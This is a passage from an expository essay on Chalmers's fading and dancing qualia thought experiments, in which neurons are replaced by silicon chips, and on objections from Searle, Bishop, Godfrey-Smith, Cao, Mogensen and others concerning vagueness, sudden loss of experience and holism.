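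In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. The chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they need converters only where they border living tissue. Later in the series, the patches of silicon grow, and biochemistry no longer plays a role in the processing inside them. In the last system, it plays no role anywhere, and the result is essentially Robot. Chalmers adds that if glial cells, the brain's other main kind of cell, contribute to the processing, they count as components and chips replace them too.

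The stages can be separate systems rather than one patient undergoing a long operation, so nobody has to remember what an earlier stage felt like. The argument depends only on what each system experiences at a given moment and what it believes about that experience at the same moment.

Chalmers imagines Dave at a basketball game, where he sees the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting, smells junk food and has a throbbing headache. Robot, in the same situation, takes in the same sights and sounds and behaves in the same way, but by assumption it experiences nothing. A system with one chip presumably experiences the game much as Dave does. Chalmers rejects the possibility that experience goes from vivid to nothing in a single step, because that would require an abrupt jump in the laws of nature. If he is right, some of the systems between Dave and Robot must have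 experiences much fainter than Dave's.

### Joe

Joe is a system about halfway along. Chalmers does not claim to know what fading would be like, but suggests that Joe's colours might turn murky or darken almost to black. For a definite case, he supposes that Joe experiences a faded pink where Dave experiences bright red. Many shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe. Joe experiences the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and the headache as a very mild twinge.

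Yet Joe is Dave's functional isomorph, so he exclaims over the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. His visual system still responds differently to slightly different wavelengths, so he can sort shades of red as well as Dave can, and he insists that they look different to him. If judging is a matter of how one's internal processes work, the mismatch extends to his judgments, because he also judges that he is seeing bright red.

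Experience often fades in ordinary life without anything so odd happening. Someone who is falling asleep has fainter experiences, but he doesn't still believe he is wide awake and having intense ones. A dog's colour experience is probably poorer than ours, and dogs are worse at telling colours apart. In both cases functioning differs along with experience, whereas Joe functions exactly as Dave does.

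Robot also claims to see bright red, and if the assumption is true, it sees nothing at all. Chalmers doesn't call this claim absurd, because a system with no experience has, in a sense, "nobody in there to be wrong". Similarly, a recorded voice that complains of a headache isn't mistaken about its pains. As Mogensen notes, the possibility of a system like Robot also follows trivially from rejecting organizational invariance, so anyone who rejects the principle has already accepted that Robot will say false things about its experience. Joe raises a new problem for them because he is conscious and is wrong about his real but faint experience of the game.

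### The premises

*Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks 2018) uses the short, two-premise form given earlier. A longer version makes it easier to see where critics can object.

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot is Dave's functional isomorph and has no experience. | Assumed for the reductio |
| 2 | A series of small replacements links Dave to Robot, and every system in it is Dave's functional isomorph. | A chip could do what a neuron does |
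| 3 | Experience does not go from vivid to nothing between two neighbours in the series. | The known fundamental laws contain no such jumps |
| 4 | So some system, Joe, is conscious but has much fainter experiences than Dave. | From 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Functional isomorphs make the same judgments about their own experience. | Judgments depend on how a system functions |
| 6 | So Joe judges his faint experience to be vivid. | From 4 and 5, since Dave judges his own to be vivid |
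| 7 | Joe is rational and attentive. | His cognitive processes work as well as Dave's |
| 8 | A rational, attentive conscious being is not massively wrong about its own present experience. | This holds in the familiar cases |

Claims 6, 7 and 8 cannot all be true. Chalmers keeps the other premises and rejects claim 1, concluding that Robot is conscious. Whether actual errors of introspection undermine claim 8, the accuracy premise, is a separate question.

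Claim 7 is open to question. Joe converses sensibly and draws no strange inferences, but Chalmers thinks nothing is wrong with him mainly because he shares Dave's organization. According to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that Joe could well count as malfunctioning, because his introspective processes misfire completely. Someone who doubts that organization determines experience may also doubt that it determines what counts as a malfunction. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer basis here, but expects someone to find one, since something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case.

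### Searle's helpless subject

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle told a similar story about replacing a brain with silicon chips, but denied that the subject would have to be wrong about their own experience. He considered three possible outcomes. The chips might have the same causal powers as the brain, so that mental life continues as before. They might preserve behaviour while consciousness shrinks away. Or they might preserve mental life while behaviour stops, leaving the patient conscious but paralysed.

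In the second outcome, the patient finds that he is going blind as the chips go in. The doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice, no longer under his control, say "I see a red object in front of me." His experience fades, as Joe's does, but he has true beliefs about it that he can't express. If this could happen, claim 5 would be false, because Dave and the patient would be isomorphs with very different beliefs.

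Chalmers replies that there is no room in the system for the new beliefs, such as the patient's amazement at going blind. The patient's remaining neurons are doing just what the same neurons do in Dave's brain, where they support thoughts about an enjoyable game. The chips can't be producing the amazement either, since Searle isn't suggesting that silicon supports the new beliefs. The remaining explanation is some interaction between neurons and chips that makes no difference to the processing anywhere, which Chalmers calls magical. He concedes that it may seem just plausible that a change of material could turn an experience from red to blue. But a change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" would be far larger, and it would disconnect thought from everything going on in the system.

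Searle supports the separation of mind and behaviour by citing patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, some of whom are completely paralysed but fully conscious. The example fits his third outcome, and Chalmers does not dispute it, because a paralysed system no longer has the original organization and so falls outside the principle. It gives little support to the second outcome. When a paralysed patient thinks "I can't move", his brain presumably differs in some way from that of a person who moves freely, whereas all the processing in the second outcome's helpless subject matches that of someone who sees perfectly well. Searle concludes that functional role, as well as behaviour, is irrelevant to whether conscious states exist, but the patients show this only for behaviour.

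The reply to Searle assumes that two systems cannot differ in what they believe about their experience unless they also differ in how they function. In Mogensen's version, noticing that one's experience has faded requires a kind of cognitive processing that depends entirely on fine-grained organization. Chalmers thinks only a very strong kind of dualist would deny the assumption about belief. It is in effect organizational invariance for beliefs, and the fading argument uses it to show that isomorphs of a conscious being are also conscious. Someone who thinks that experience depends on biology but belief doesn't has to accept that a case like Joe's is possible. Someone who thinks that *both* depend on biology can resist the argument more easily. The objection that there is "no room for new beliefs" counts against a patient who acquires the thought that he is going blind, but not obviously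 against a Joe who gradually stops having any beliefs about his experience while still producing speech about it.

### Can silicon do what neurons do?

Claim 2 assumes that a chip can replace a neuron without changing the organization. Chalmers saw no reason in principle why prosthetic neurons should be impossible, since prosthetic limbs already existed and he expected prosthetic eyes in the foreseeable future. Philosophers who have looked more closely at cells are less sure that such a replacement is possible.

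Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, stresses how strange living matter is at the nanometre scale. Water molecules hit every larger molecule in a cell trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions, not by having parts push one another as in ordinary machines. Living systems also change how they respond just by responding, whereas engineers design computers to change as little as possible through use. He concludes that, as chips replace neurons, the systems in the series will differ more and more in both their internal workings and their behaviour. The behavioural differences might lie in timing, or in how much an action varies from one occasion to the next. He thinks they would be effects of the internal differences that matter, and would not themselves remove experience.

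Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the functions of a brain tightly limit what could carry them out. Neurons do much more than fire or not fire. Nitric oxide, which spreads through tissue instead of crossing a synapse, affects them, and so do astrocytes, glial cells that help to regulate synapses. For some purposes the working unit may be smaller than a neuron, such as one of its branches. Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Cao suggests that the computation needed to simulate all this chemistry on a chip could add up until the laws of nature rule out some simulations in the time and space available.

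This objection differs from Searle's. Searle was willing to imagine chips that keep a person's behaviour going without producing consciousness, while Godfrey-Smith denies that the chips would do the same things. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness* makes much the same distinction, though it warns that there is often some ambiguity. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* describes the argument of Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Block as the best-known case against the idea that consciousness could exist in very different materials.

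Chalmers answers that this would not affect organizational invariance, since the principle covers only functional isomorphs. He says the same about the possibility that neurons do something no computer could compute. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. If no silicon isomorph of a brain is possible, then a silicon isomorph without experience is also impossible, as Chalmers wanted to show. But that conclusion would no longer give any reason to expect a silicon system to be conscious.

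Chalmers also considers the more modest worry that isomorphs might exist even if step-by-step replacement fails for a technical reason, such as a lack of space in the skull for the chips. He replies that gradual replacement must be possible between *some* pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those pairs. This seems to answer the worry about the skull, but not Cao's objection that there may be no silicon isomorph to replace the brain with.

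A silicon system might come close to being an isomorph without being one. Godfrey-Smith points out that functional similarity is a matter of degree, and that "the same behavioural dispositions" can mean different things depending on how finely one describes behaviour. Suppose that Joe's reactions are slightly less variable than Dave's but that he still judges the uniforms to be bright red. His error is then just as gross as before. The chips would remove it only if they changed what he judges about his experience, as drowsiness does. Godfrey-Smith doesn't establish that they would, but he does show that Chalmers cannot simply stipulate that cognition stays fixed as silicon replaces living tissue.

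### From chips to homunculi

If we accept claim 2, the argument also applies to much stranger systems than Robot. We could replace Dave's neurons one by one with tiny homunculi that do the same jobs, or with people of normal size outside the body, connected to it by radio. At the end of the series, a crowd controls the body, much as the population of China does in Block's thought experiment. If the crowd has no experience, then some earlier system in the series is conscious but has faded experiences that it wrongly judges to be vivid. Chalmers therefore concludes that the crowd is conscious too, though the fading argument doesn't establish whether its experiences are of the same kind as Dave's.

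Chalmers then gradually reduces the number of homunculi to one. When one takes over another's job, it keeps a written record of the state of the component the other looked after. Eventually, a single homunculus does all the work, moving between a vast number of records, reading some and updating others. This is close to Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. Chalmers accepts that the system would have experiences if the marks on paper kept the causal organization of the original. He doesn't attribute those experiences to the homunculus itself, which only enables the records to affect one another.

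A single worker spending one second per neuron would take over 3,000 years to update 10¹¹ records once. But functional organization is defined by which states depend on which, not by speed, so slowness alone doesn't stop the system from sharing Dave's organization. However, slow homunculi can't be mixed with neurons running at their normal rate. To preserve the pattern of interaction at every stage, the whole series would have to run in slow motion, or the homunculi would have to be extraordinarily fast.

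### Bishop's clockwork robot

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, borrowed the series method to attack the view that going through the right computational states is enough for experience. He started from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Suppose the two-relay lamp device starts with both relays open, and somebody holds down the button for a whole run. Relay A closes at the first tick, relay B closes at the second, and nothing changes after that. A simple counter that reads 1, 2, 3, 4 goes through a matching series if we interpret 1 as "both open", 2 as "A closed, B open" and every higher number as "both closed". With enough ingenuity, we can interpret the successive states of a rock in the same way. So if going through the right states in the right order were enough for experience, rocks would have it too.

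Chalmers accepts the usual answer that a counter lacks the lamp device's organization because it doesn't satisfy the same counterfactuals. If someone had let go of the button, the device would have done something else, but the counter would have kept counting.

Bishop replied with two robots. R1 runs a program that duplicates the fine-grained organization of a conscious being. It looks at a red square throughout and keeps reporting its colour. Bishop then deletes, one at a time, the parts of the program that this run never uses. In the lamp device, these would be the rules for what happens when the button is up. The robot still goes through the same states and gives the same reports, but it gradually loses its ability to respond to anything else, until it becomes R2, which can only run through a fixed sequence. If R1 experiences bright red and R2 does not, the experience must stop being bright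 red somewhere in between. But neighbouring robots differ only in code that neither runs, and Bishop found it implausible that experience could depend on that difference. He concluded that R2 has the same experience as R1, and so, by Putnam's mapping, does any open physical system. He took this to refute functionalism.

Chalmers replied on his website that deleting the unused parts would plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs bit by bit. The fading qualia argument needs a subject whose cognitive states stay the same while his experience fades, and Bishop's series doesn't provide one. Chalmers's reply fits a functional account of belief, on which part of believing that the square is red is being ready to change one's mind if somebody swaps it for a green one. R2 has lost that readiness. R2 is also not a functional isomorph of R1, since every deletion removes some of the dependencies that make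 up R1's organization.

Bishop had tried to answer this kind of reply in advance. He imagined that the link between R1's camera and its image memory broke, so that the memory contained a red square whatever was in front of the robot. R1 would no longer respond to what it looked at, but its program would run on the same data as before, so he argued that its experience should stay the same, as in a hallucination of red. Chalmers answered that losing input is different from losing the capacity to think about it. He compared an ordinary person, a blind person and a humanoid programmed in advance to go through one fixed series of brain states. He thought that the first two are conscious but that the humanoid most plausibly isn't.

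Bishop's point, however, was about causes rather than mistaken beliefs. He asked how an unused piece of program could affect what a robot feels. Chalmers said that it is hard to see how *any* physical property could affect consciousness, and that if the connection is a contingent law, the law might well involve both what a system does and what it would do. Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment*, observes that opponents of functionalism can say the same about any other property, including being made of neurons. A dualist could hold that silicon gradually destroys Joe's beliefs while his behaviour stays the same, in which case Joe would not be wrong about his experience. Chalmers can answer that his chips preserve the organization while Bishop's deletions do not, but this works only for someone who already accepts that organization determines belief.

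Mallah also doubts that Chalmers's reply covers every version of Bishop's series. Suppose the deletions affect only the visual areas, not the parts of the system that form beliefs about experience. Those parts still receive the usual signals, so the system keeps believing that it sees red. If its visual experience fades, it is wrong about its own experience, and the loss of beliefs can't explain the error away.

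Mallah, himself a functionalist, prefers to answer Bishop by accepting such errors. He imagines removing parts of a brain and feeding the remainder exactly the signals it would have received from the missing parts. If a brain adding 23 and 45 lost the part that handles the units, the rest would still add the tens and have no sign that anything was missing. Mallah thinks consciousness would likewise shrink unnoticed as more of the brain was removed, and that replacing working parts with clockwork ones amounts to removing them. This blocks Bishop's conclusion that R2 must be conscious, but it gives up the accuracy premise, which Chalmers needs for his own argument about Joe.

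## Must experience either fade or suddenly vanish?

The fading qualia argument depends on Joe, the conscious system halfway along the series who judges his faint experience to be vivid. Chalmers derives Joe's case from a dilemma. If Dave has vivid experience and Robot has none, then somewhere between them experience either fades before it disappears or goes from vivid to nothing in a single step. Chalmers argues that the single step is too implausible to take seriously, so his opponent has to accept cases of faint experience like Joe's.

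Number the systems from 1 (Dave) to n (Robot), and let v(i) be how vivid the experience of system i is. The dilemma follows logically if every system has a definite value of v, even if that value is zero. Since v(1) is high and v(n) is zero, either some system has a value in between, or v drops from high to zero between two neighbours, i and i + 1. Some critics defend the sudden drop, while Mogensen's main reply rejects the assumption that every system has a definite value.

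Other critics accept fading. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists three possible outcomes of replacing neurons one at a time: consciousness vanishes at some threshold, fades until the last neuron is replaced, or persists throughout. Functionalism implies that it persists. Fading follows from the position of Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory. On this theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, not on the functions it performs.

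### The case against sudden loss

If qualia could suddenly disappear, replacing one neuron with a chip could take someone from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing. An experimenter could switch back and forth between the neuron and the chip, making a whole field of experience vanish and return. Chalmers found this bizarre. He also thought that any particular cut-off would be arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason why experience should vanish at 50 per cent silicon rather than 25. If one replaced the critical neuron bit by bit, exchanging a few molecules would end the experience.

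The blinking is less strange than it sounds. Mogensen points out that some perception researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in discrete frames with gaps between them, like a film. If so, we should expect the gaps to go unnoticed, because we experience nothing during them. A person whose experience blinks off and on need not be wrong about any experience he has.

Chalmers's main objection to sudden vanishing is that a law that took experience from vivid to nothing at one point would be unlike any fundamental law known so far. In all the known laws, he says, when one magnitude depends on another continuous magnitude, a small enough change in the second makes only a small change in the first. Gravity, for example, weakens smoothly with distance.

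He anticipated an objection from nonlinear dynamics, the study of systems in which small causes can have very large effects. He replied in a footnote that the dependence in such systems is very steep but still continuous. There will be intermediate cases with intermediate values, and for experience those would be cases of fading. He added that the steepness usually comes from many gradual dependencies acting together, and that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity".

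In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides offers two counterexamples. Light can knock an electron out of a metal only if its frequency is above a threshold, although frequency varies continuously. And if someone cuts through a rope one fibre at a time, at some point the rope fails and the vase hanging from it falls.

Neither example quite fits, because Chalmers's claim was about magnitudes, and in both cases a continuously changing magnitude accompanies the abrupt event. The escaping electron's energy rises smoothly from zero as the frequency passes the threshold, and the vase passes through every height on its way down.

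Aides also asks why a principle taken from physics should apply to qualia. Chalmers believes that physical facts would give us no reason to expect consciousness if we did not already know about it. On his view, separate laws connect physical states with experience, and nobody has yet written one down. His evidence that these laws are continuous is that the laws of physics are continuous. That is a reasonable guess, but it extends a pattern from one kind of law to another, and it makes a sudden loss of experience unlikely rather than absurd.

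### A model of sudden loss

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, try to show that experience could disappear suddenly without any discontinuous law. They argue that the states a dynamical system settles into are often what matter about it, because it spends most of its time in them, and that a tiny change in an underlying parameter may abruptly change which states it can settle into. This abrupt change is a *bifurcation*. According to *Psychiatric Illnesses as Disorders of Network Dynamics* (2018), bifurcations might explain the sudden onset of some psychiatric illnesses and the sudden shifts in behaviour and neural activity when an animal learns a new rule.

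Let H be the vividness of a person's experience and let L represent the number of active neurons in the brain, on a scale that can go below zero. Sebastián and Martínez imagine that H changes over time according to this equation:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

H stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. That happens at H = 0 and, for large enough L, also at

H = √[(1 + √(1 + 4L)) / 2].

When L is above −0.25, this second value is stable, meaning that H returns to it after a small disturbance. Below −0.25, the inner square root has no real value and only H = 0 remains. The table gives the highest stable value of H as neurons are lost.

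| L | Highest stable value of H |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

Someone who starts at L = 0 loses a little under a third of his vividness as L falls to −0.25. Losing one more neuron then removes the state he was resting in, and his experience "falls off a cliff", as Sebastián and Martínez put it.

Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation of this kind, and say only that we should not assume otherwise. He also points out that H still passes through every value between 0.7 and zero as it falls, so Chalmers's claim about magnitudes still holds. The *stability* of certain values does change abruptly, but stability is arguably not a magnitude. Nor can a person be conscious only while H is stable, since any value of H above zero means that the person is having some experience.

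The fall might not even be fast. If L is below −0.25 by a small amount ε, H stays near 0.7 for roughly π/√ε units of time before it drops. That is about 31 units for ε = 0.01 and about 314 for ε = 0.0001. The equation doesn't specify how long a unit is, so it could be a microsecond or a year.

Mogensen's criticism does not affect the model's implication that no system in the series can *remain* at a vividness of, say, 0.3. If the fall in vividness took a tenth of a second, Joe would be badly wrong about his experience for only that long, which is much easier to believe than an error that lasts a whole basketball game. So if experience did obey such an equation, and the fall were quick, Chalmers would lose his best example.

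But there is a particular reason to doubt that it does so in the replacement series. The bifurcations that neuroscientists study are changes in neural activity, and Chalmers's chips preserve the pattern of activity. If a brain has a tipping point, all its isomorphs have the same one and stay on the same side of it. L would therefore have to affect vividness without changing the processing.

### Is it a heap argument?

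A long series of tiny changes reminds many readers of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". A million grains of sand make a heap. If taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then repeating the step often enough leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Critics suspect that Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time relies on the same faulty reasoning.

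Some versions of the replacement argument do have this form. In *Position*, a paper on whether it is permissible to unplug an AI that seems sentient, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) state it in three steps. First, replacing one neuron with an identically functioning chip is a negligible change, so the person's consciousness remains the same. Second, repeating the replacement eventually turns the whole brain into silicon. Third, since every replacement preserved function, the final brain is conscious too.

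Chalmers's argument reaches the same conclusion from different premises.

| | One-more-chip induction | Fading qualia argument |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Dave is conscious. | Dave is vividly conscious. |
| Claim about neighbours | If a system is conscious, so is the next one. | No system is vividly conscious if the next has no experience. |
| Claim about the middle | none | No rational, attentive conscious system is massively wrong about its own experience. |
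| Conclusion | Robot is conscious. | Robot is conscious. |

Suppose that vividness falls by one point at each step, from 100 to 0. The last step takes a system from barely conscious to not conscious. This contradicts the induction's claim about neighbours but not Chalmers's claim, since a barely conscious system is not vividly conscious. Chalmers replied to the sorites charge along these lines. He said that heap arguments work by ignoring the borderline cases between heaps and non-heaps, whereas his argument allows a continuum from the start and then gives an independent reason, Joe's error, for thinking that the middle cases cannot occur.

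So it is possible to refute the induction without refuting the fading argument. Bekkers and Ciaunica hold that consciousness is fundamental and that a living, self-maintaining body is what an individual subject looks like from outside. On their view, each chip removes part of the subject. His thoughts might feel more and more "mechanized" or "foreign" until only a talking automaton remains. This denies the induction's first step but accepts the fading that Chalmers argues against. If the subject can tell that his thoughts have become foreign, he is in the position of Searle's helpless patient, and Chalmers's question about where the new beliefs could come from applies to him too.

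Bekkers and Ciaunica cite people with artificial limbs, one of whom compared the experience to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But these people can report that something feels wrong, so their functioning has changed along with their experience.

*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), which discusses whether a person would survive the transfer of his mind to a computer, gives another reply to the sorites charge. In a sorites, everyone agrees that the endpoints differ. We know that one grain is not a heap, and the puzzle is where the heap ended. In gradual replacement, whether the endpoints differ is itself in dispute. This is correct, so nobody can reject the induction merely because its conclusion is false, as one can with the heap. But that is no reason to accept the induction. The premise that one more chip makes no difference sounds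 just as convincing as the premise that one grain makes no difference, which is unreliable.

The reply also helps Chalmers less than it might seem to, because his reductio has to start from his opponent's assumption that Robot has no experience. Within the argument, then, the endpoints do differ, as they do with heaps, and the opponent can describe the middle of the series using whatever explanation of heaps she likes.

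### Between fading and vanishing

Mogensen agrees that the fading argument is not a sorites, but he thinks that vagueness still allows a third possibility besides fading and sudden loss. Early in the series, it is determinate that the system has Dave's vivid experience of the game (E). In the middle, it is indeterminate whether the system has E, but determinate that it has no *other* experience. Late in the series, it is determinate that the system has no experience at all. No one sees a tepid pink uniform at any stage, but as chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear whether anyone is seeing the bright red one.

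One common theory of vagueness, *supervaluationism*, makes this precise. A vague word such as "heap" has no single exact boundary, but many exact boundaries would fit the way we use it. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these boundaries, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. In a version that allows degrees of truth, a sentence is truer the more of these boundaries it is true on.

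Suppose, for illustration, that the proportion of silicon rises through the series in steps of one per cent, and that there are 40 permissible cut-offs, at 31, 32 and so on up to 70 per cent. On each, a system has E if its proportion of silicon is less than the cut-off.

| Silicon | "This system has E" is true on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 40 of 40 cut-offs | true |
| 40 per cent | 30 of 40 | indeterminate |
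| 50 per cent | 20 of 40 | indeterminate |
| 60 per cent | 10 of 40 | indeterminate |
| 70 per cent | 0 of 40 | false |

Joe is at 50 per cent. The sentence "Joe has E and the next system does not" is true only if the cut-off is 51, so it is true on 1 of the 40. The same goes for every other neighbouring pair in the borderline region. No sentence that places the loss of experience between a particular pair is true, and in this sense there are no suddenly disappearing qualia.

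Joe isn't a case of fading qualia either. On 20 of the cut-offs, he has Dave's vivid experience and describes it correctly. On the other 20, he has no experience to be wrong about. So there is no cut-off on which Joe is both conscious and massively wrong about his experience, and the series contains no counterexample to the accuracy premise.

Joe falsely insists that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen sees no special problem in this, since Robot would make the same claim. The accuracy premise is about conscious beings, and we have no agreed examples of borderline consciousness that would justify extending it to borderline cases.

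This description suits someone who thinks that consciousness is essentially a kind of brain activity, just as water is essentially H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. On such a theory, E might be identical to one large-scale pattern of brain activity. The chips preserve the pattern but make it doubtful whether what has the pattern is still a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else.

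### Can consciousness have borderline cases?

Many philosophers would reject the middle of Mogensen's series. They think that either there is something it is like to be Joe or there is not, and that even the faintest experience counts as experience. Chalmers shares this intuition, as do Searle, Colin McGinn and Michael Tye. If they are right, every system has a definite value of v, and the original dilemma returns.

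Mogensen replies that few people have argued explicitly for this intuition, and that evolution counts against it. Human beings evolved from single-celled organisms in very many small steps, and it is hard to believe that one mutation separated the first conscious creature from its unconscious parents. If there are no borderline cases, the only alternatives to such a mutation are that everything is conscious or that nothing is.

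Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, likewise argues that if materialism is true, experience must have arisen gradually. He mentions images that this idea evokes, such as waking from sleep, light dawning and colours emerging, but these also fit a creature that determinately has a dim experience. Chalmers describes experience as fading as one moves back along the evolutionary chain from people to trilobites, and he accepts this because functioning changes too. Evolution therefore supports gradual change more clearly than it supports the indeterminacy that Mogensen needs, though a defender of dim experience still has to say where the dimmest experience begins.

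Mogensen's better reply is that the intuition that consciousness is sharp comes close to begging the question. It is plainly vague how much of an active system has to be neural tissue for its activity to count as brain activity. So anyone who finds it plausible that consciousness is identical to a kind of brain activity has reason to expect consciousness to be vague too. Insisting that consciousness is sharp assumes that this theory is false, but the fading argument was supposed to give the theory's supporters a reason to abandon it.

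The reply works less well for a dualist who thinks that only neurons produce experience. She thinks that a law of nature connects experience with brain activity, not that the two are identical, and it would be odd for a fundamental law to contain a term as vague as "brain". She can't work out from Mogensen's argument what her law implies for Joe, so Chalmers's dilemma is still a problem for her.

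### Ever fainter handwriting

In the example with 40 cut-offs, the sentence "Some system is the last to have E" is true on every cut-off, because each makes a different system the last. Supervaluationists must therefore count the sentence as true without qualification, even though no particular system can truly be called the last. A rival theory, *epistemicism*, holds that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover, so one particular neuron would mark the end of Dave's experience. Mogensen therefore offers a second defence, which accepts that vivid experience stops at some point and denies that this is a problem.

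He imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The marks are the *vehicle* that carries the content, and they get fainter, but even the last legible sentence describes bright yellow socks. The content stays the same for as long as there is a sentence, then vanishes suddenly.

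Experience also has content, since Dave's experience represents the uniforms as bright red. Mogensen suggests that replacing neurons degrades the vehicle of this content in the same way. On this view, the uniforms look as bright to Joe as they do to Dave until one small change leaves the vehicle too degraded to carry any content, and the experience ends.

In Chalmers's picture of fading, by contrast, the content of the experience changes. An experience of tepid pink represents a different colour from an experience of bright red, and that is why Joe's judgments are false. If only the vehicle of the experience fades, Joe is right that the uniforms look bright red to him.

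He would still not notice that the vehicle had degraded, but Mogensen doesn't find this surprising. G. E. Moore observed in 1903 that when we try to attend to our experience of the blue sky, we usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If it is rare or difficult to become aware of features of an experience apart from what it represents, a rational and attentive person could easily miss them.

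The analogy answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, because nobody thinks a mysterious law of nature determines when the last sentence becomes illegible. It is less clear that the analogy answers the charge of discontinuity. When the last legible sentence becomes a smudge, the marks on the paper hardly change, and whether a sentence remains depends on what counts as a sentence. For a materialist who identifies E with brain activity, the end of experience can be a similarly small change. But if the felt redness is something over and above the vehicle, it disappears all at once, and the abrupt law that Chalmers objected to is still needed.

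In 2006, Nick Bostrom made a similar-sounding suggestion, that Dave's and Joe's experiences differ in quantity but not in quality. Joe would have less experience in the sense in which there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Since the quality is the same, he would not be wrong about how the uniforms look.

As Mogensen points out, we also need to know what happens in the rest of the series. If reducing the quantity always preserves the quality, then Robot has the same kind of experience as Dave, and the opponent of organizational invariance is wrong. If it preserves the quality only up to the final step, a vivid experience disappears at that step, and Bostrom did not dispute Chalmers's case against sudden loss. Bostrom could say that the quantity shrinks smoothly to zero, so that no magnitude jumps. But he would then have to explain how the last small quantity of fully vivid experience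 can disappear without a break in the laws of nature, and appealing to quantity does not explain this.

### All of the experience or none of it

Both of Mogensen's defences depend on the claim that Joe never has an experience different from Dave's. This seems plausible if chips replace neurons at random across the brain. But if they first replaced all and only the neurons that encode visual information, Joe would presumably go on hearing the crowd and feeling his headache while seeing nothing. He would then be conscious and completely wrong about whether he could see, and Chalmers's argument would work as before.

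To rule this out, Mogensen relies on *holism* about experience, the view that each part of a person's total experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. If the total experience is one large-scale pattern of brain activity, then the activity that encodes the crowd's roar produces an experience of sound only as part of that pattern. In Joe, the pattern still includes visual information, which the chips now carry. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has all of Dave's experience, including the visual part. If it does not, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether Joe has any of Dave's experience.

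Holism does not have the absurd implication that people with a damaged visual cortex have no experience. Their brains still form an overall pattern that lacks visual information but is entirely neural, so they have a complete experience without sight.

Still, the view has the strange consequence that enough silicon in Joe's visual areas could put his headache in doubt, even though every neuron involved in the pain is intact and working normally. Mogensen grants that holism is controversial and that one can reject it without begging the question against biological theories of consciousness. Someone who already thinks that experience is a single whole may accept the consequence, but it seems at least as odd as Joe's mistakes about colour.

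Chalmers cannot easily raise this objection, because he accepts a form of holism himself. He and Tim Bayne defended it in 2003 to explain why a person's sights, sounds and pains at one moment all belong to a single experience. Philosophers who reject holism can keep the fading argument, but some reject holism because they locate visual experience in local activity at the back of the brain, and such theories raise separate doubts about the accuracy premise. Mogensen cites Geoffrey Lee as arguing against holism on other grounds, but thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections.

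## The dancing qualia argument step by step

Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has experience of some kind. Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red. Chalmers rejects using the same argument to rule this out. That argument relied on Joe, a partly silicon system between Dave and Robot who would be badly wrong about his own experience. If Robot sees blue, nobody in the series between Dave and Robot has to be wrong about their experience.

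### Why the fading argument misses inverted qualia

Hues can be arranged in a circle, with red and blue a third of the way round from each other. If the whole circle turns slightly from each system to the next, the look of a ripe tomato drifts from red towards blue, and the looks of lemons, grass and sky shift by the same amount. The hues of any two things stay as far apart as they were for Dave, and bright colours stay bright.

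A system halfway along will correctly say that the uniforms are vivid and that two similar reds look different to it. It will also say that it is having a "red" experience, which is true if this means the kind of experience that red things usually give it. Joe, by contrast, was wrong because fading had removed the brightness and many of the distinctions he claimed to experience.

Human colour space isn't perfectly symmetrical, but Chalmers grants his opponents one that is. He also allows that the systems in the middle might have to see colours he could never experience, which would be odd but not vastly implausible. Someone who already believes that Robot calls a blue experience "red" has no reason to object to milder versions of the same mismatch. So Chalmers constructs a case in which one person has two different experiences, instead of looking for a mistaken system in the middle.

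### Ten steps from red to blue

Chalmers marks the points in the series where chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on up to 90. Including the two ends, this gives eleven systems and ten steps. He argues that red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to add up to the difference between them, so at least one of the steps must make a noticeable difference.

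Suppose that one unit is the smallest difference between two colour experiences that a person can notice, and that red and blue are 40 units apart (a made-up figure). If each of the ten steps between them covered less than 4 units, together they would cover less than 40, so at least one step must cover 4 units or more. In general, if the ends are D units apart and there are k steps, the largest step is at least D/k. If the ends were only 9 units apart, all ten steps could be 0.9 units, and none would have to be noticeable.

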